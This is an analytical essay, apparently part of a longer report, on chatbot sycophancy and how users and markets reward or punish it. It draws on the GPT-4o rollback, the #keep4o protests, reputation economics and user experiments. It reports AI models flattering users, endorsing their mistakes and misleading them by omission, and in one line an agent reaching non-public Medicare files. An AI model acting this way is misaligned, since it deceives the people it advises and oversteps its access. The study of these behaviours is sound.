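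Some users blamed the flattery on training, arguing that human raters reward answers that agree with them, or that the model had picked up people's taste for validation from the text they write. Many others called it a business decision to keep people subscribed. One person quoted what appeared to be ChatGPT's standing instructions to match the user's "vibe". A third group blamed users, either for asking confused or leading questions or for collectively teaching the model to please.

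The first two explanations both trace the flattery to OpenAI, but they imply different remedies. If flattery is an accident of training, a user might expect the company to fix it after complaints, but if the company flatters people to keep them subscribed, complaints will matter less to it than cancellations. Noshin and colleagues don't say how common each explanation was. They estimate only that about 0.05% of the discussion mentioned training on human feedback as the cause, and warn that such keyword counts are approximate.

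Users' responses often had no visible effect on the market. Around 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions that users wrote to make ChatGPT more critical. These users get franker answers and keep paying, while other users still get the default. Some people skipped over the compliments. Others moved to a competitor such as Grok, so OpenAI did lose customers.

Forum users also disagreed about whether flattery was a fault. By keyword count, roughly 10% of the discussion was positive about it and a little over 9% was negative. Some people said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them through trauma or loneliness. The people posting had noticed the behaviour and wanted to write about it, so we can't use their posts to estimate how many users, like Ana, were pleased with an answer and unaware that anything was wrong.

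### Attachment to a version and anger at its developer

A model version can have a reputation quite different from its developer's. The clearest case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from most users' menus. Protesters used the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire the model, and it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

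*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One user tied the identity of a companion called Rui to the model version, insisting that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui", although the app and the company were the same as before.

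The same users often blamed OpenAI. One asked others not to hate GPT-5 because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy", judging the two versions and their developer separately. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were also more likely to make demands about users' rights (28%, against 15% of other posts), but grief showed no such pattern. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts that posted publicly, so it shows that people can hold these attitudes together but not how many ChatGPT users did.

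In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the movement until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. The largest identifiable theme, in 15.3% of the posts clear enough to classify, was how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether it deserved trust. Experiences with GPT-4o came next, at 14.9%. In 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, users asked OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility, and in 42% they asked it to keep or restore the model.

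These shares are provisional because a language model, GPT-4o mini, did the sorting, and Wu has so far checked only part of its work, using 200 posts and one human coder. The small gaps between categories may change with a fuller check. The broad finding is more secure, because Lai and another researcher read every post in the smaller sample and found the same mixture of affection for the version and anger at the company.

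Loyalty to the version also made it harder to punish the developer. Someone who has lost trust in an airline can fly with another, but only OpenAI could supply GPT-4o. Lai found few reports of people moving elsewhere, and in Wu's much larger collection only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives. Most protesters tried to change OpenAI's decision. They succeeded in August, when the company brought the model back, but failed in February.

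This pressure made OpenAI offer an old model for longer and give about two weeks' notice before the final retirement. It did not make any model franker. Supporters called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), so a developer reading their complaints would have had little reason to make the next version less warm. A model can be warm without flattering users, but users who miss a model may not distinguish between the two.

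Even devoted users could credit or blame the wrong model. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. If someone chose GPT-4o that autumn and received an unusually cool reply, it may have come from another model.

### One name for many products

Umbrella branding is the practice of selling several products under one name. In *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (1988), Birger Wernerfelt argued that a company that puts a bad new product under a trusted name risks the sales of everything else that carries it. Customers can therefore take the name as some assurance about a product they haven't tried.

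A simplified version of the argument shows what this assurance depends on. Let G be the extra profit from selling a poor product under the trusted name, L the profit that the company would lose across its whole range if customers found out, and p the probability that they do. The company has a reason to keep the poor product away from the name if:

p × L > G

If L is 100 and G is 10, then p, the chance that customers find out, must be more than 10%. For ChatGPT, L is large because a user who gives up on the brand stops paying for every version of it. But p may be small when the fault is flattery. Ana took eight months to discover that her plan was bad, and she might have blamed the failure on the street or the weather.

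Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) deals with groups whose members choose their own conduct. Outsiders see only part of each member's record, so they also judge members by the group's record. A bad group reputation can persist after the people who caused it have left, because newcomers who expect distrust have less to gain by behaving well.

Similarly, users who remember that ChatGPT flattered them may distrust its next version before trying it. But one company trains all the versions and suffers when their shared name loses value, so it keeps most of its incentive to make them behave well even when users judge them together.

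The label "AI" is different because rival companies share it. Suppose ten companies of equal size sell assistants, and one company's flattery puts people off all of them. That company bears only about 10% of the lost business, and its competitors bear the rest. If people generalise as they did in the experiments with Ezal, some of the punishment for flattery falls on developers who avoided it. Users who compare named products, as some did on Reddit, put more of the loss on the company responsible.

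Renaming or retiring a version resets part of a brand's record, because a review of GPT-4o is weak evidence about GPT-5. The company loses goodwill along with the complaints, as OpenAI found when users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to keep GPT-4o.

Retiring a model can also make its past behavior impossible to check. When Wu was writing, OpenAI still offered software developers a fixed copy of GPT-4o from November 2024, but it had released no fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT users knew. People could no longer put the same questions to that version to find out whether it had been as kind, or as flattering, as users remembered.

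When an incident is serious enough for a public inquiry, responsibility attaches to the developer's name. In 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public Medicare files in Australia. OpenAI had to answer for it at a parliamentary hearing, since neither the agent nor the model version could testify or commit to changes.

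## How a shared reputation can deter flattery

Blaming a developer helps the next person with a coffee cart only if the developer then trains its models differently. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes how reputation could discipline AI agents that sell their labour. Copies of one agent can work many jobs at once, and clients' reviews of them all go into a single history that affects what later clients will pay. In the paper's model the agent weighs its own future income, whereas with a chatbot the developer does this.

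### From one complaint to a changed model

A shared reputation deters flattery if six things happen in turn:

1. The company serves everyone with one policy, meaning one way of responding to each kind of message, so it can't flatter Ana without flattering other users.
2. Some of those users notice.
3. They report it where other users will see it.
4. Other users believe the report and cancel, switch or never sign up.
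5. The company loses more from this than it gained by flattering everyone.
6. The company works out what drove people away and retrains the model, or foresees the loss and never trains the model to flatter.

The chain can break at any step. A model that flattered only the people least likely to object would break it at the start, and this is more likely once the model has notes about each user. Ana noticed nothing for eight months. A user who fixes the problem with custom instructions may never complain, and people who read a complaint may enjoy being flattered. If Ana had used her bank's app, the bank would have lost her business, rather than the model's developer. And if subscriptions fall, the developer may not know why, so it might blame a competitor's new features and leave the flattery alone.

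Retraining after complaints helps later users but comes too late for Ana. She would have got better advice only if the company had expected the loss.

### An illustration with 1,000 users

The figures here are invented to show how the steps fit together. Suppose a company has N = 1,000 users, and each brings in v = $10 a month. Its monthly discount factor is δ = 0.9, so it values a dollar next month at 90 cents today, which allows for users who would have left anyway. A user who leaves for good costs the company this much in later income:

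v × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = v × δ/(1 − δ) = $10 × 9 = $90

Flattering everyone brings in a one-time $2 per user, perhaps because some people upgrade to a more expensive plan. Each user notices the flattery with probability p = 0.01.

If the users who notice leave without telling anyone, the company expects to lose 10 of them. That costs $900, less than the $2,000 gain, so flattery is profitable. If instead a single user's discovery makes the flattery public and 5% of all users then leave, the company is very likely to lose money, because the chance that at least one user notices is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. It would lose 50 users and about $4,500, which is more than it gains from flattery.

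The break-even share of departures is $2/$90, or about 2.2%. Ten users leave anyway, so flattery becomes unprofitable once they lead about a dozen others to leave too.

Flattery is slightly profitable if it comes to light only after eight months, as it did for Ana, because the company multiplies the loss by a discount factor of 0.9⁸. It is also profitable if the users who leave come back after three months, because each departure then costs the company only about $24.

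| What users do | Share who leave | Loss per user | Does a $2 gain outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who notice leave quietly | 1% | $0.90 | Yes |
| A report spreads at once | 5% | $4.50 | No |
| A report spreads after eight months | 5% | $1.94 | Yes |
| A report spreads at once, but leavers return after three months | 5% | $1.22 | Yes |

### What sharing adds

A company with a million users has more to lose from exposure than one with a thousand, but it also has more to gain from flattery, so size alone doesn't give it a stronger reason to be careful. With a million users, flattery in the example brings in $2 million and exposure costs $4.5 million, the same ratio as before.

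Economists have found something similar in companies that compete in several markets. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, asked when such contact helps companies cooperate to keep prices high. A company that undercuts its rival in one market may face retaliation in all of them. This threat isn't necessarily a stronger deterrent, because a company that expects retaliation everywhere may as well undercut everywhere and collect the gains. Neubauer (1999) notes that when the companies and markets are all alike, linking the markets doesn't change whether cooperation is feasible.

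Linking markets can help when they differ. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives an example with two rivals. In an ordinary market, they can keep prices high if δ, the weight they give the next period, is at least 0.5. In a second market, the next period counts for only δ², so they need δ² to be at least 0.5, or a δ of about 0.71. If undercutting in either market brings retaliation in both, the spare deterrence in the first market can make up for the shortfall in the second. The two conditions then merge into δ + δ² ≥ 1, and a δ of about 0.62 is enough to keep prices high in both markets.

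Users also differ in whether they notice flattery. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 users always notice it and leave, the other 970 never notice, and nobody reports anything. A company that could treat the two groups separately would be frank with the 30 and flatter the rest. If it has to treat everyone the same, flattery brings in $2,000 but drives away 30 users worth $2,700 in total. The company then does better by being frank with everyone, so the attentive users protect the others. If fewer than about 22 users notice and leave, flattery is more profitable, and the others depend on users reporting it.

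Reports pool what users detect, so the number of users does matter here. Suppose that only one in a hundred of the people who notice the flattery writes about it where others will read it. With 1,000 users, ten notice, and there is about a 10% chance that any of them writes about it. If none does, the company loses only those ten users. Its expected loss is therefore about $1.24 per user, and flattery is profitable. With a million users, someone will almost certainly write about it, and the loss returns to $4.50 per user.

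A large population also produces more mistaken complaints. Thomas studies a version of this problem in which companies can't tell a rival's secret price cut from a bad month. In one of his examples, each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a bad month, and the companies stop cooperating when a bad month occurs. The probability that cooperation ends in both markets is 1/16 if the companies treat them separately, but 7/16 if a bad month in either market ends cooperation in both.

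Suppose that one user in 1,000 would accuse even a frank model of flattery. If a single accusation drove away 5% of users, a frank company would lose them 63% of the time, at an expected cost of about $2.85 per user. Flattery would raise that cost to $4.50, but the extra $1.65 is less than the $2 gain, so flattery would again be profitable. Users would deter flattery better by waiting for several accusations before leaving. If they left only after five, a flattering company would lose them about 97% of the time and a frank one less than 1% of the time.

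Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, considers companies for which each extra dollar of profit matters less than the last, because of taxes, managers' incentives or trouble raising money. Losing business in every market at once hurts such a company more than the sum of the separate losses, so contact across markets makes cooperation easier to sustain. An AI developer that depends on investors may well be in this position.

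### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In its second account of the April update, published on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, including the reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but OpenAI suspects that together they led the model to flatter users.

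For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tried a handful of them on some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language.

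The two sources differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some felt the model was "slightly off". Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both sources agree that the formal evaluations looked good, the trial users liked the model, and OpenAI launched it despite its testers' doubts. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for flattery, whereas Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

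OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained right away. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an older version of the model, which took about a day. Free users got the older version first, according to The Decoder (2025).

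The system prompt may have contributed to the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported a hacker's claim to have extracted the prompt, which included an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone. If the text is genuine, OpenAI could remove some of the flattery overnight by rewriting the prompt, but had to replace the model's weights to remove the rest.

In the first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The second account contained more specific changes to how it approves models. OpenAI would:

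- treat faults of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user metrics look good;
- add tests for flattery to its pre-launch checks;
- take the judgement of hands-on testers more seriously;
- sometimes let volunteers try an update first;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The last of these should help users most directly, because people can hardly judge a version if they don't know that it has changed.

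OpenAI also promised more personalisation, saying that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. This could weaken a shared reputation's power to deter flattery, because the more the model's behaviour varies between users, the less one person's complaint helps others predict what they will get.

### What OpenAI wrote about memory

The first account doesn't mention memory. In the second, OpenAI lists better use of memory among the changes in the update, each of which "may have played a part". It also says that "in some cases, user memory contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy", but that it has no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy.

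This is a narrow claim, since making flattery worse is different from causing it. OpenAI also gave no figures or examples. Stored notes may have given an already flattering model more to agree with, or training the model to use memory better may also have changed its weights. The remark is compatible with both explanations, so we can't conclude from it whether memory leads a model to learn flattery. The lack of evidence for a broad effect isn't very reassuring, because OpenAI had no launch evaluation that tracked flattery at the time.

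### How far the case supports the mechanism

Several of the steps happened as described. One default model served nearly everybody, users noticed the flattery and said so publicly, and OpenAI changed the model. The episode also suggests that a small trial can fail to reveal what the public will object to, since the people in the trial had liked the same version.

It is much less clear that users left. Neither account mentions lost customers or revenue, and OpenAI acted within three days, before most people would have got round to cancelling. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the episode an "embarrassing reputational stumble". Embarrassment, or fear of later losses, may have been enough to make OpenAI act.

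Reputation led OpenAI to correct the problem here, but it had not deterred the company from launching the update. OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid, and its testers had doubts, but it went ahead because the trial results were good. Deterrence may be more likely next time because OpenAI has promised to change its approval process so that warnings about flattery are formally considered before a launch.

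A sceptic could say that users forced a correction only because the flattery was absurd, and that the case tells us little about milder flattery. The rollback supports this objection. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, but Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, conceded that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o stayed the default until August. Public pressure therefore removed the worst version in days, but milder flattery remained.

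### Mild flattery and how to measure it

Mild flattery presumably earns a company less, so a smaller loss should deter it. If it brought in 20 cents per user in the example, the break-even share of departures would fall to 0.22%, or about two users in 1,000. But the company would struggle to tell why two people had left. Deterrence also fails if detection falls faster than the gain as flattery gets milder, which I suspect is usually the case when the praise is plausible.

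TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* illustrates how hard mild flattery is to see. Reddit users disagreed about whether ChatGPT had become franker or only better at hiding its flattery. The reporter told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it replied, "I agree with part of that". In a fresh chat, she gave the opposite opinion and got "Broadly, yes". One pair of answers proves little, because replies vary and one of the opinions may be better supported. But a user who sees only one of the two chats cannot notice the shift.

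Tone can also mislead users. In a study published in *Science*, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues tested 11 models and found that, on average, they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of cases from a Reddit forum where members had judged that user to be in the wrong. Forum verdicts are an imperfect standard, but the gap is large. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* lists GPT-5 among the models tested, so the problem continued after the rollback.

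When the researchers then made the delivery of the answers more neutral but kept the content the same, the effect on users did not change, as co-author Cinoo Lee explained in WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users, says new study* (2026). Many users recognise flattery by its stock phrases, so a company could train its model to drop those phrases but still endorse what users say, and receive fewer complaints for advice that is just as bad.

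Published measurements could reveal flattery that individual users miss. OpenAI says that GPT-5 gives over two thirds fewer sycophantic answers than earlier versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. This is the company's own figure, and it is relative, so it could describe a fall from 30% of answers to 9% or from 3% to 0.9%. OpenAI has also worked with more than 80 licensed clinicians on a new evaluation. It mainly checks whether the model recognises an emergency, asks suitable follow-up questions and directs people to human help, but it also includes everyday relationship problems in which constant approval could do harm.

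OpenAI reports that its newer models followed safety rules in 99% of long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86%. Outside groups have also reported improvements. The non-profit laboratory Transluce, for example, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, encouraged delusional thinking and dependence less. These results are important, but they concern people in distress, and a model could do well on all these tests and still praise Ana's customer estimate. We also can't credit reputation alone for the progress, because OpenAI also faces at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o.

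In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used a measure closer to Ana's case. They wrote two opening messages for each of 30 decisions, with the user leaning opposite ways, and sent all 60 to 54 models from eight companies. They then compared how many arguments each model gave for and against the user's leaning. Anyone can use such a test to compare named products, and a shared reputation depends on such comparisons. The average model was about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their main experiment, which gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no clear trend in sycophancy over time.

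Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford found a worse trend when they repeated the original tests for 50 well-known model behaviours on 20 newer models, Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger. The two studies used different prompts, so both may be right. Neither gives much evidence that public criticism has steadily reduced mild flattery across the industry.

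Mild flattery may also do less damage than its critics fear. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving, with or without talking to a chatbot first. Although the chatbot favoured their initial leanings, it brought the average choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and it made their answers more accurate where a right answer existed, apparently because it still raised enough points they had overlooked. This is reassuring about the average user, but flattery can still harm someone like Ana, whose assistant left out the one point that mattered.

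When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the benefit largely disappeared, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that result is statistically weak. Users may therefore punish a company that goes well beyond today's level of flattery, even without a public scandal. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's level may be close to what users like best. If so, a company has little commercial reason to reduce it.

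## How a shared reputation can reward flattery

Users can punish flattery only once they recognise it. Until then, it may improve a company's reputation. In the first week, Ana's assistant agreed with her about a plan she believed in, and she would probably have recommended the assistant to a friend who asked. An argument two economists made about newspapers explains why sensible people make this mistake.

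### Why agreement looks like accuracy

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, consider readers who want only the truth but can't check it, so they judge a newspaper by what it prints. A careless newspaper makes more mistakes than a careful one, so it more often contradicts beliefs that are probably true. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably suspect that the newspaper has poor information. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy may therefore hold back a surprising story that it believes.

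The same inference works for an assistant. Suppose a user is 80% sure of a claim, and thinks an assistant is equally likely to be always right or to answer at random between "true" and "false". By her own estimate, an assistant that is always right would agree with her 80% of the time, and one that answers at random would agree 50% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives her belief that the assistant is always right:

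If it agrees: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40/0.65 ≈ 62%

If it disagrees: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10/0.35 ≈ 29%

Her belief that the assistant is always right started at 50%, so agreement raises it and disagreement lowers it, although she has learned nothing about whether the claim is true. If the assistant agrees with her on five unrelated claims that she holds with the same confidence, that belief reaches 91%, even if the assistant only repeats her opinions.

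People do seem to judge sources more favorably when the sources agree with them. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which people rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing and better done when the results supported their own views. Psychologists often take this as evidence that people like to hear that they are right, but Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that it fits equally well with their own explanation, that people take agreement as a sign of accuracy. The difference matters for reputation because a user who mistakes agreement for accuracy would want to know about the mistake, while a user who enjoys agreement may be happy to keep paying for it.

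The inference can also affect training, because the people who rate a model's answers often can't check them either. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a theoretical paper that relates the sycophancy of AI errors to how people evaluate AI, cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people rate answers higher when they match the user's beliefs. They also found that training a model to score well on such ratings can sometimes make it more sycophantic and less truthful.

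### How much a source would slant

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers may suspect that a newspaper slants its reports. A few newspapers always know the truth and print it. The rest, ordinary newspapers, have information that is right with probability π and can print whatever they like. Readers think one side of a question is true with probability θ, which is at least one half but less than π. If readers never learn the truth, an ordinary newspaper protects its reputation by contradicting them exactly as often as a newspaper that always knows the truth would.

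Suppose θ is 80% and π is 90%. Readers expect a perfect paper to contradict them 20% of the time. An honest ordinary paper would contradict them 26% of the time, because some of its information is wrong. To look perfect, it has to suppress some of its unwelcome findings. In the most informative equilibrium, the share it suppresses is:

(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π] = 0.06/0.26 ≈ 23%

From the readers' point of view, this lowers the paper's overall accuracy only from 90% to about 88%. But the harm falls on readers whose belief is false, because the paper now corrects them 69% of the time instead of 90%. Ana was in this position, as she was confident about her customer numbers but mistaken.

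Gentzkow and Shapiro show that when perfect papers are rare, a rule forcing papers to report honestly would raise an ordinary paper's profits without harming its readers, because they would pay more for honest reports. An ordinary paper can't get this gain without the rule. If readers expected it to be honest, it could improve its reputation by agreeing with them, so it would have a reason to slant its reports again.

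### When users learn the truth

If users later find out who was right, the incentive to flatter can reverse. In the example with the 80% claim, the user's estimate of the chance that the assistant is always right rises to 67% if its answer proves correct and falls to zero if it proves wrong.

Suppose the assistant's information makes it 90% likely that her claim is false. Its average standing with her would be:

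| | If it agrees with her | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| She never learns the truth | 62% | 29% |
| She always learns the truth | 7% | 60% |

For a company that cares about this average, disagreeing is the better choice only if she has more than about a 38% chance of learning the truth. Delay also weakens the incentive to disagree. If she is certain to learn the truth after eight months, and the company discounts the future by 10% a month, disagreeing is only slightly better for its reputation than agreeing. In that case, a chance of more than about 11% that she blames something else, such as the weather, makes agreeing the better choice.

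Gentzkow and Shapiro found several kinds of reporting in which quick feedback seems to keep people honest. When weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Sports editors at the *New York Times* showed no overall favouritism towards New York's two football teams in their predictions from 1994 to 2000, although many readers presumably wanted those teams to win. Other researchers have found that analysts' forecasts of company earnings become less biased as the announcement approaches. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of feedback, but the sports predictions are good evidence that newspapers don't always print what their readers want to hear.

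Advice about plans and relationships seldom brings feedback this clear. A business can fail for many reasons, and a bad plan sometimes succeeds. Following bad advice can also prevent someone from finding out that it was wrong. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he should apologise to his sister, and it tells him he did nothing wrong. If he doesn't apologise as a result, he never learns how she would have responded.

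Even clear feedback may not expose an assistant that misleads by omission. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Ordinary chatbots behaved much like one told to confirm the user's guess, supplying examples that fitted it. The examples were all valid under the true rule, so users could never have caught the chatbot in a falsehood. But they also never saw the examples that would have challenged their guess, and could become very sure of it on little evidence. If Ana reread her conversation after the coffee cart closed, she might find no false statements of fact in it.

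### Competing sources and mixed audiences

A rival can provide the missing feedback. In a version of Gentzkow and Shapiro's model with several independent newspapers, competitors learn the truth and report it to protect their own reputations. A newspaper that slants its story therefore risks exposure, and slant falls as the number of competitors grows. If one owner controls all the newspapers, adding more does not reduce slant, because an ordinary owner's newspapers confirm one another's stories.

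Ana could have asked a second assistant about her plan. If it ran on the same model under another company's name, it would have been more like a second newspaper with the same owner than a competitor. A rival developer's model would have been a better check, but still not a very good one. Competitors in the newspaper model know the truth, whereas another assistant would have known only what Ana told it. It might also have flattered her, since all 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

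A mixed audience can also keep a newspaper honest. If half of its readers believe one thing and half the opposite, a slant that pleases one half displeases the other, and in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model the newspaper then reports honestly. If the two groups read different newspapers, each newspaper may slant towards its own readers.

An assistant can agree with users who hold opposite opinions, because it answers each of them separately. It doesn't need memory to do this, since users often reveal what they think in their first message. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Two people with opposite opinions could therefore both conclude that the same assistant had good judgement.

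Pooling many users' experiences normally makes a shared reputation more accurate because their individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Mistakes caused by flattery don't, because they all favour the assistant. A million ratings may therefore be no more accurate than ten, but they would make people more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Do people prefer flattering assistants?

People often tell researchers that they want AI to be truthful, but *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) warns that they may prefer something else in an actual conversation. Experiments on this question have produced conflicting results.

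The strongest evidence that flattery wins users comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* study that compared 11 models with human advisers. It included three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

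After the live chats, participants rated the flattering chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, or about 9%. They rated their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher, or about 13%. They also trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more. The flattery also led them to rate their own conduct 25% more favourably and made them 10% less willing to make amends.

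Participants didn't seem to know they were being flattered. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), comments about objectivity were about as common for the flattering chatbot as for the critical one. We would expect this if people were mistaking agreement for accuracy.

Flattery can also sway people who are sceptical of AI. In one experiment, participants read a reply about a dispute. Half believed that a person had written it, and half believed that an AI had. Those who believed an AI had written it trusted it less, but the flattery affected their judgement of the dispute about as much as it affected the others'.

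In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, each participant discussed some decisions with an ordinary chatbot and others with a more flattering one. The more flattering chatbot had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The instruction raised the share of the chatbot's arguments supporting the participant's leaning from 62% to 77%.

Participants rated the more flattering chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on five-point scales. On average, about 65% of participants wanted to use the same chatbot again. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more flattering chatbot, though this result was statistically weak. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o had a larger effect, raising the usefulness rating by 0.18 points and the share who wanted to use the chatbot again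 by more than five percentage points. A company could therefore make its chatbot much more flattering while also upgrading the model, and still see its ratings rise.

The more flattering chatbot also made participants more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did, but it seems to have improved their accuracy less on questions with a right answer. Participants may have noticed that it was less helpful, but not that it had made them overconfident.

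### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Cheng and colleagues (live chat) | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Less flattering chatbot | Had instructions to treat the user's conduct as unjustified | Similar to ordinary ChatGPT |
| More flattering chatbot | About as affirming as leading commercial models | Much more flattering than commercial models |
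| Subject | A personal conflict | 30 decisions, mostly economic |
| Measure of demand | Stated likelihood of returning | Choice of chatbot for a later task |
| Effect of more flattery on demand | Up about 13% | Down 1.5 percentage points |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably the level of flattery they tested. Cheng and colleagues compared a level roughly typical of today's chatbots with outright disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical level with a much higher one. The results would be compatible if people preferred the typical level to both alternatives.

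The critical chatbot in the live chats was also a rather poor stand-in for an honest adviser, because it had instructions to treat people's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they had done. The researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were presumably in the right. If they disliked a chatbot that condemned them anyway, they may have shown good judgement. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

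*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) partly fills this gap. In one of its studies, 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance, so the preference for flattery isn't only a dislike of criticism. Still, more than 45% chose one of the others, which suggests a market for franker assistants.

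People who chose the flattering chatbot tended to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging chatbot more often called its advice the most objective. Choosing the flattering chatbot therefore looks more like a preference for agreement than a mistake about accuracy. Both are probably common, but learning the truth would correct only the mistake.

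The demand for flattery may also depend on the subject of the conversation. Someone who describes a quarrel has their self-image at stake and may never find out who was right. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could earn money by choosing well, which gave them a reason to value arguments they had overlooked. Participants were also keener to consult a chatbot about questions with a right answer than about moral ones. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have stronger effects where people's identity or pride is involved. People often ask chatbots for personal advice, so results from economic decisions may understate the demand for flattery in everyday use.

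The measures of demand also differ. Participants in the live chats only had to say how likely they were to return, and their answers had no consequences for them. Conlon and Schwardmann carried out the chatbot choices of a randomly selected 1% of participants. Their measure is better in principle, but participants may not have thought much more carefully when the chance that their choice would count was so small.

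Neither study followed people for long. Cheng and colleagues measured reactions after a single session, and Conlon and Schwardmann's chats lasted about three minutes each in an experiment that took about an hour. Over months, users might tire of praise or learn that some of the advice was bad. They might also come to rely on an assistant that always takes their side. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

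Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users want some validation, but only up to a point. Their tests of other models are consistent with this, because the small upward trend in sycophancy since 2024 could easily be due to chance. Even if the trend were real, models would take about ten years to become as flattering as the more flattering chatbot in the experiment. But a stable level doesn't prove that companies have found the amount of flattery users like best. Criticism of episodes such as the GPT-4o update may have stopped flattery from rising further, or training methods may have changed little.

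### Flattery that users take for quality

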